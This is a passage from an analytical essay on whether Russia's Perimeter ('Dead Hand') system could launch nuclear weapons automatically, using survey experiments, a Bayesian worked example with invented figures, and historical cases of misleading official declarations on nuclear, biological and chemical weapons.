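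Oddly, the MPs were more willing to back down when the threat was automated, although they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more cautious about the worst case. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make a retreat easier to justify to voters. The study did not test either explanation, and with 117 people in the sample, the result could also be due to chance.

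The War on the Rocks article gives the public effect as "over 13" points. This figure may come from the second survey, since Schwartz and Horowitz mention more than 1,000 citizens in the article. They present it alongside the MPs' nine points, although the public figure measures belief and the MPs' figure measures willingness to back down. They later acknowledge that the results are inconsistent and call the changes "meaningful but modest".

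All three studies measure how people in a threatened country react. They contain no evidence of what Russia intends or whether its leaders think automation would help them. The researchers also removed the main practical obstacle by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. They write that their results may give states an incentive to automate, "just as the Soviets did" with Dead Hand. But the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, also called Perimeter, to retaliate after a nuclear attack, not to protect an invasion, and very probably left the decision to a crew.

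### Why it might pay to bluff

If automated threats work, a state can gain from appearing to have automated its launch without doing so. A short calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose NATO thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Russia would carry out a threat if Putin decides, and a 90 per cent chance if a computer does. NATO doubts the computer exists and gives it a probability of only 10 per cent. The overall risk it faces is then

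0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 5% = 13.5%.

The claim has nearly tripled the risk NATO perceives, even though NATO thinks the claim is probably false. If Russia is bluffing, the real risk is still 5 per cent, and Russia has avoided the danger that its own machine might malfunction. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise argue that a target need only see a reasonable chance that the claim is true.

The other side can work this out too. The more a state would gain from bluffing, the less reason anyone has to believe its claim, and the 10 per cent in the example might fall to almost nothing. A true claim would be very hard to prove, because no state would show an enemy the source code of its launch system. A public test might show that the equipment works, but not that it is switched on or that nobody can override it.

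Some things could still make a claim of automation believable. Recent progress in AI makes it technically plausible. A leader who is losing a war may seem desperate enough to take the risk, and announcing it publicly puts his reputation at stake. Spies or intercepted messages might support the claim or show that it was false, which would discredit later claims.

Bluffing also carries a risk that the calculation leaves out. An enemy who believes that a machine might launch by mistake may be deterred, but may instead attack the command posts before the machine can launch. Khalin's statements about an automatic mode would fit a bluff as well as a real capability, so there is reason to look for independent evidence.

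### A threat that nobody has heard

An automated threat can make an enemy back down only if the enemy knows about it. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009), a comment on the secrecy around Perimeter, takes its title from Dr Strangelove's complaint to that effect in Stanley Kubrick's film. In the passage Lovegood reproduces, Thompson attributes the secrecy partly to a fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. If Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain the Soviet leaders, only they had to know about it.

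Soviet secrecy about Perimeter suggests that the leadership did not build it mainly to frighten Washington. This evidence is not conclusive, because Moscow also kept quiet about its less alarming arrangements. Podvig notes that it never tried to explain to the United States that its command system was designed to wait for proof of attack. He doubts that the Americans would have believed it, since they were very sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. They might also have disbelieved an announcement about Perimeter.

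In 2009 Thompson told ABC News that top American and Russian officials were still reluctant to discuss the system. Karakaev and Medvedev have since mentioned it in public, but neither said that it was switched on or what would make it launch. To deter NATO from defending Estonia, a Russian leader would have to announce that the system was on and what would trigger it, as Putin does in the experiment. Russia would not need to announce an automatic backup meant only to retaliate for a nuclear attack or to reassure its own leaders.

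## How to weigh the fragments against the official statements

The Russian government promises human involvement in nuclear matters, while a retired general writes that one of Russia's launch systems can work automatically. Readers will draw opposite conclusions from this material depending on whether they trust official sources or insiders. A safer method is to list the competing explanations first, then check how well each accounts for every piece of evidence.

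### Three hypotheses

1. People decide and machines only support them. The leaders judge the attack as it happens, while machines sort the warning data and carry the orders.
2. A pre-authorised crew decides. Once the leaders have activated the system, officers in a reserve command post may launch if sensors report nuclear explosions and the leaders have gone silent.
3. A machine can launch. After activation, the system can send the launch order with no further human act.

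An official who says that the president decides and a retired colonel who says that a duty crew decides may both be telling the truth, but about different stages of a war. Suppose the radars report an attack at 10:00. At 10:10 the president is alive and in contact with his forces, so the decision is his, as the official says. By 11:00 explosions have destroyed Moscow, and the decision has passed to a duty crew in the Urals, as the colonel says.

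An automatic system could exist alongside a crew, since Khalin describes equipment with two modes. The hypotheses must not overlap if they are to be used in a calculation, so it helps to define each by the furthest that Russia has arranged to delegate the launch decision at any stage of a war. "Leaders only" means that nobody below the national leadership may ever make the decision. "Crew" means that officers may make it, but the system cannot launch without them. "Machine" means that Russia has a working mode that can launch with no human act after activation, even if Russia would normally rely on a crew.

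These definitions make many statements less useful than they first appear. For example, Karakaev said that the system for delivering combat orders is automated, not automatic, but this could be true of the everyday command network under all three hypotheses.

### How well each hypothesis explains the evidence

The ratings below are rough judgements of how likely each item would be if a given hypothesis were true. People often confuse this with how likely the hypothesis is, given the item.

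| Evidence | Leaders only | Crew | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A decree gives the nuclear decision to the president | Almost certain | Very likely | Very likely |
| The 2026 national report claims "determining" human involvement | Very likely | Very likely | Likely |
| Russia votes against resolution 80/23 | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Karakaev and Yesin say that Perimeter is in service | Possible | Very likely | Very likely |
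| Soviet documents record that the leaders did not back an automatic mode | Likely | Likely | Possible, if Russia added the mode later |
| Khalin writes that retaliation can be automatic | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Fairly likely |
| Medvedev jokes about the Dead Hand | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The first three rows differ little across the columns. A government that reserved the decision for its leaders would issue the decree and the report, but so would one that had installed an automatic mode and wanted to look careful. The second government might even be sincere, since states understand human control differently. The vote doesn't help distinguish the two either, since three Western powers that say they maintain human control also voted no.

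Karakaev's and Yesin's statements are some evidence against "leaders only", though the command rockets could exist only to relay the president's order. Only the Soviet documents and Khalin's article give much evidence on whether a crew or a machine would make the launch decision, and they support opposite answers.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century English clergyman, turns such judgements into a calculation. In its odds form, it reads:

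posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses. If the odds are 1 to 4 and there are no other possibilities, the first hypothesis has a probability of 20 per cent. The prior odds are a person's odds before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are their odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

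**The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates about Russia.** To keep the example short, I compare only "machine" with "crew" and leave out "leaders only". Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, that a machine can launch.

The first piece of evidence is an official assurance of human involvement. Suppose the government would give this assurance with a probability of 90 per cent if a crew had to act, and 80 per cent if a machine could launch. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.89. The odds that a machine could launch therefore fall from 0.25 to 0.22, and the probability from 20 to 18 per cent. The assurance barely changes the estimate because the government would probably have given it in either case.

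An invitation to foreign inspectors would matter much more. Suppose there is again a 90 per cent chance that a government whose system needed a crew would issue one, but only a 9 per cent chance that a government hiding an automatic mode would. The ratio of the second chance to the first is 0.1, which would lower the reader's estimated probability of an automatic mode from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent.

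Next, a retired general who led the work writes that the system can retaliate automatically. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that he would write this if it were true, and a 10 per cent chance if it were not, since he might be boasting or describing a design that nobody approved. His statement is then three times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the odds from 0.22 to 0.67, or a probability of 40 per cent.

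Ten newspapers then report what the general wrote. Journalists would repeat such a striking claim whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio for all ten articles together is about 1, and the probability stays at 40 per cent. A reader who counted each article as a separate source would multiply the odds by 3 ten more times, or by 59,049 in total. That would make him more than 99.99 per cent certain, even though the general is the only source.

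A colleague from the same project would be stronger evidence than a newspaper report but weaker than an independent witness, because he may know the equipment himself or may be repeating the general's account. If he had a 60 per cent chance of supporting the general when the claim was true and a 40 per cent chance when it was false, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and his support would raise the claim's probability from 40 to 50 per cent.

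The table shows the same calculation from three starting points, without the colleague. The last column is for a reader who trusts the general less and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance he would have made the claim even if it were false.

| Starting probability that a machine can launch | After the official assurance | After the general's article as well | The same, with less trust in the general |
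| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| 20% | 18% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 47% | 73% | 52% |

Readers who agree about all the evidence can still end up at 12 or 73 per cent, because they started with different probabilities and the evidence is too weak to bring them together. Someone who started at 5 per cent would need a combined likelihood ratio of 19 to reach even odds, and public articles are unlikely to provide evidence that strong.

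The starting point also needs a reason. A reader might choose 5 per cent because the Soviet leadership declined to adopt an automatic mode, or 50 per cent because that decision was made forty years ago and the technology has changed. But a reader who uses the Soviet refusal to set the starting point cannot count it again as evidence.

### An American assurance that was misleading

How much weight to give the official statements depends on how readily a government would give a reassuring but inaccurate account of a secret arrangement. Historians can now compare several old declarations with what outsiders later learned, and the closest parallel to the Russian case is American.

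During the 1964 presidential campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, raised the subject of pre-delegation. Johnson (1964) responded in *Remarks in Seattle on the Control of Nuclear Weapons* that release "would come by Presidential decision alone". Yet six months earlier he had approved secret instructions that allowed senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without him.

*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* gave Johnson a summary of the instructions a week after the speech. They covered four situations. In two, commanders could fire nuclear weapons at military targets in the air or at sea without contacting the president, if the delay would stop them from preventing an imminent attack. In the other two, a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on American forces abroad, they first had to make every effort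 to reach him. If they could not reach him after a Soviet nuclear attack, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack the Soviet Union.

The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions in late 1959 giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and that John F. Kennedy let them stand. Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had occurred. The Soviet designers of Perimeter later used sensors for the similar task of confirming an attack.

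A defender of Johnson could argue that his approval in March was the presidential decision, just as a Russian lawyer could argue that advance approval satisfies the 2024 decree. That argument does not support Johnson's other claim in Seattle, that he controlled the weapons "in all foreseeable circumstances", because the instructions existed precisely for circumstances officials had foreseen in which he could not. Bundy considered the Seattle position inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception". He advised Johnson to acknowledge that instructions existed for some special contingencies, but according to the National Security Archive, Johnson never corrected the record.

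Time's *The Fear & the Facts* reported during the campaign that Johnson had already delegated such authority. The magazine was right and the president was misleading, but ordinary readers could not tell. Scholars began referring to the instructions in the early 1980s, and the government released the first substantial documents in 1998.

This case shows that a government can publicly describe the leaders-only arrangement while keeping a crew arrangement in reserve. Johnson's account was accurate for ordinary circumstances, but it left out what would happen if nobody could reach him, which is the situation that matters most for judging Perimeter.

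Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide to respond. Fourteen months later he recommended the updated instructions anyway. So an official's sincere warning about a danger is weak evidence that his government avoids it, and the same applies to Putin's praise of Petrov.

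Until October 1968, the American instructions also left commanders less choice than the word "human" suggests, and people would have carried them out almost mechanically. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes a record of a White House meeting that month. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, the standing orders had called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. President Johnson's advisers called this dangerous, and he changed the orders.

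### The no-first-use pledge of 1982

The Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first is harder to judge. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Kremlin N-arms pledge*, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko read it to a special session of the United Nations on behalf of Leonid Brezhnev, and it took effect immediately.

Ten years later, the German defence ministry reported on about 25,000 documents from East German army files. The report, which the Cold War International History Project (1992) published in translation, shows that commanders in many Warsaw Pact exercises practised using nuclear weapons, either in response to an attack or as a surprise first strike. The National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005) introduces a larger collection from all eight original members of the alliance. This collection includes plans to use nuclear weapons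 first, ostensibly to pre-empt NATO.

The dates make it hard to call the pledge a simple lie. The two documents that the National Security Archive cites as evidence for first use date from 1977 and 1978, before Brezhnev made the pledge. In the East German files, operational plans for nuclear use disappear from the exercise papers for some time after 1981 and return in 1988. In a 1989 staff exercise, officers practised devastating the border areas of Schleswig-Holstein with 76 nuclear weapons.

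The Soviet side may have respected the pledge in its exercises for a few years, or the records that would show otherwise may be missing. Staff had standing orders to destroy exercise documents, and Soyuz-83 is the only exercise in its series from which any survived. *By Blood, Not Ballots* (Boll, 1994) also describes a pause in the mid-1980s, but the article relies heavily on the same East German files, so it adds little independent support.

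Other papers don't settle the matter. Streletz (1987), in *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker*, repeated the promise inside the East German leadership, with no foreign audience to impress. But he was summarising a doctrine that the alliance announced publicly the same month. The CIA judged in 1986 that Soviet leaders would approve first use only to pre-empt large-scale nuclear use by NATO or to prevent a general defeat.

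Military preparations conflicted with the pledge at least some of the time. But the German report found no documents on how the political leaders would have decided, and no war tested whether they would have kept the pledge. Russia dropped the pledge in November 1993.

### Biological weapons, and two declarations that inspectors checked

The Soviet Union's pledge not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons was false. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. It then expanded a secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged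 it in 1992.

Russia's declarations under the New START treaty fared much better when checked. From 2011, American inspectors could visit Russian bases up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, Russia declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. For years Washington reported that Russia was complying. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them, so this record of accuracy covers only the years when inspectors could check.

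Chemical weapons show what inspection can miss. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and in September 2017 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed that Russia had destroyed them all. Six months later someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent of the Novichok type, which Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies it. The inspectors could confirm the destruction of the declared stock, but not that Russia had declared everything.

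| Declaration | Could outsiders inspect? | What tested it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American president alone releases nuclear weapons, 1964 | No | Declassified documents, 34 years later | Misleading |
| No Soviet biological weapons, 1972 | No | A defector and a new president, 17 to 20 years later | False |
| No Soviet first use of nuclear weapons, 1982 | No | An ally's captured files, 10 years later | In conflict with some military plans, never tested in war |
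| Russian warhead numbers, from 2011 | Yes | Inspectors at the bases, from the first year | Accurate where checked |
| Russian chemical weapons stock | Yes, at declared sites | Inspectors during destruction, completed in 2017 | Declared stock destroyed, completeness disputed |

Further public statements from the same officials did not resolve the doubt in any of these cases, apart from Yeltsin's admission about a programme he had inherited. In *Soviet Concepts of War in Europe* (1971), CIA analysts similarly complained that propaganda coloured the Soviet military press, which had given them only limited insight into when Moscow might first use nuclear weapons. Secret Warsaw Pact documents acquired over the previous year had given them a clearer picture. Modern Russian journals may be more candid, but they deserve similar caution on the subjects that censors guard most closely.

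### Why the record is only a rough guide

Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate of misleading declarations. A lenient judge would count two, the American assurance and the biological weapons pledge, while a harsh one would add the no-first-use pledge and the chemical declaration. Even if everyone agreed on three out of five, a standard 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent.

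The cases are also not a fair sample. Historians write about declarations that turned out to be false and rarely study true statements about dull arrangements. On the other hand, there must be false declarations that have not yet been exposed. The cases also involve different governments, decades and weapons. A promise about future conduct, like Brezhnev's, is a different kind of claim from a count of warheads.

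Finally, under Bayes' rule, the weight of a declaration depends on how likely a government would be to make it if it were false, compared with how likely if it were true. The share of declarations that prove false doesn't measure this. To estimate those two probabilities, researchers would also have to count the governments that said nothing. The American case does show that the first is not close to zero, even in a democracy with a free press. The contrast between the inspected and uninspected declarations is more useful than any overall rate. It suggests that Russia's assurance about human involvement, which nobody can inspect, should receive less weight than its old warhead counts.

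### Common errors

The Basic Principles do not mention Perimeter or officers with advance authority, but this omission is not a denial, because a state that had both and kept them secret would also leave them out. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reports that Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read his instructions, and that each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Even people who wrote top-secret American studies on the weaknesses of nuclear command could not discuss them freely.

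A government's silence is weak evidence of guilt unless the government would ordinarily have spoken. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, observes that the debate over generative AI in defence does not specifically mention nuclear weapons, and that this does not show whether governments plan to use it in nuclear systems. In 1998 the White House refused to comment on pre-delegation, while unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that elements of it still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). The White House would normally have refused to comment whether or not the sources were right.

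A second mistake is to read capability as intention, for example by treating Khalin's "technical possibility" of automatic retaliation as a plan to use it. Detailed preparation is stronger evidence of intention than equipment alone, but it can still mislead. Boll reports that East Germany had printed 4.9 billion marks of occupation money and struck 8,000 bravery medals for a war against the West. The army plainly took its plan seriously, yet leaders in Moscow and East Berlin never ordered the attack.

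Translation can unintentionally change a claim. After the Soyuz-83 exercise, Marshal Kulikov, the commander of the Warsaw Pact's forces, spoke about a future war. In the Cold War International History Project's version, such a war "compels us to take into account the entire arsenal of weapons of mass destruction". In Boll's version, it "forces us to use our entire arsenal". The first wording could describe ordinary planning, while the second means the army would use the weapons. Both English versions came through a German report of a briefing by Streletz, so neither gives Kulikov's own words. Translators can also confuse the Russian words for "automated" and "automatic", or mistranslate *kontrol* as "control", so a claim that depends on one of these words should be checked in the original.

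People also take threats, such as Medvedev's joke, as technical descriptions. Someone making a threat chooses words for their effect on the listener, and "Dead Hand" is more frightening than "reserve command post with a duty crew". Reassurances call for the same caution. In Seattle Johnson also promised that "neither a madman nor a malfunction could ever trigger nuclear war", which no engineer could have guaranteed.
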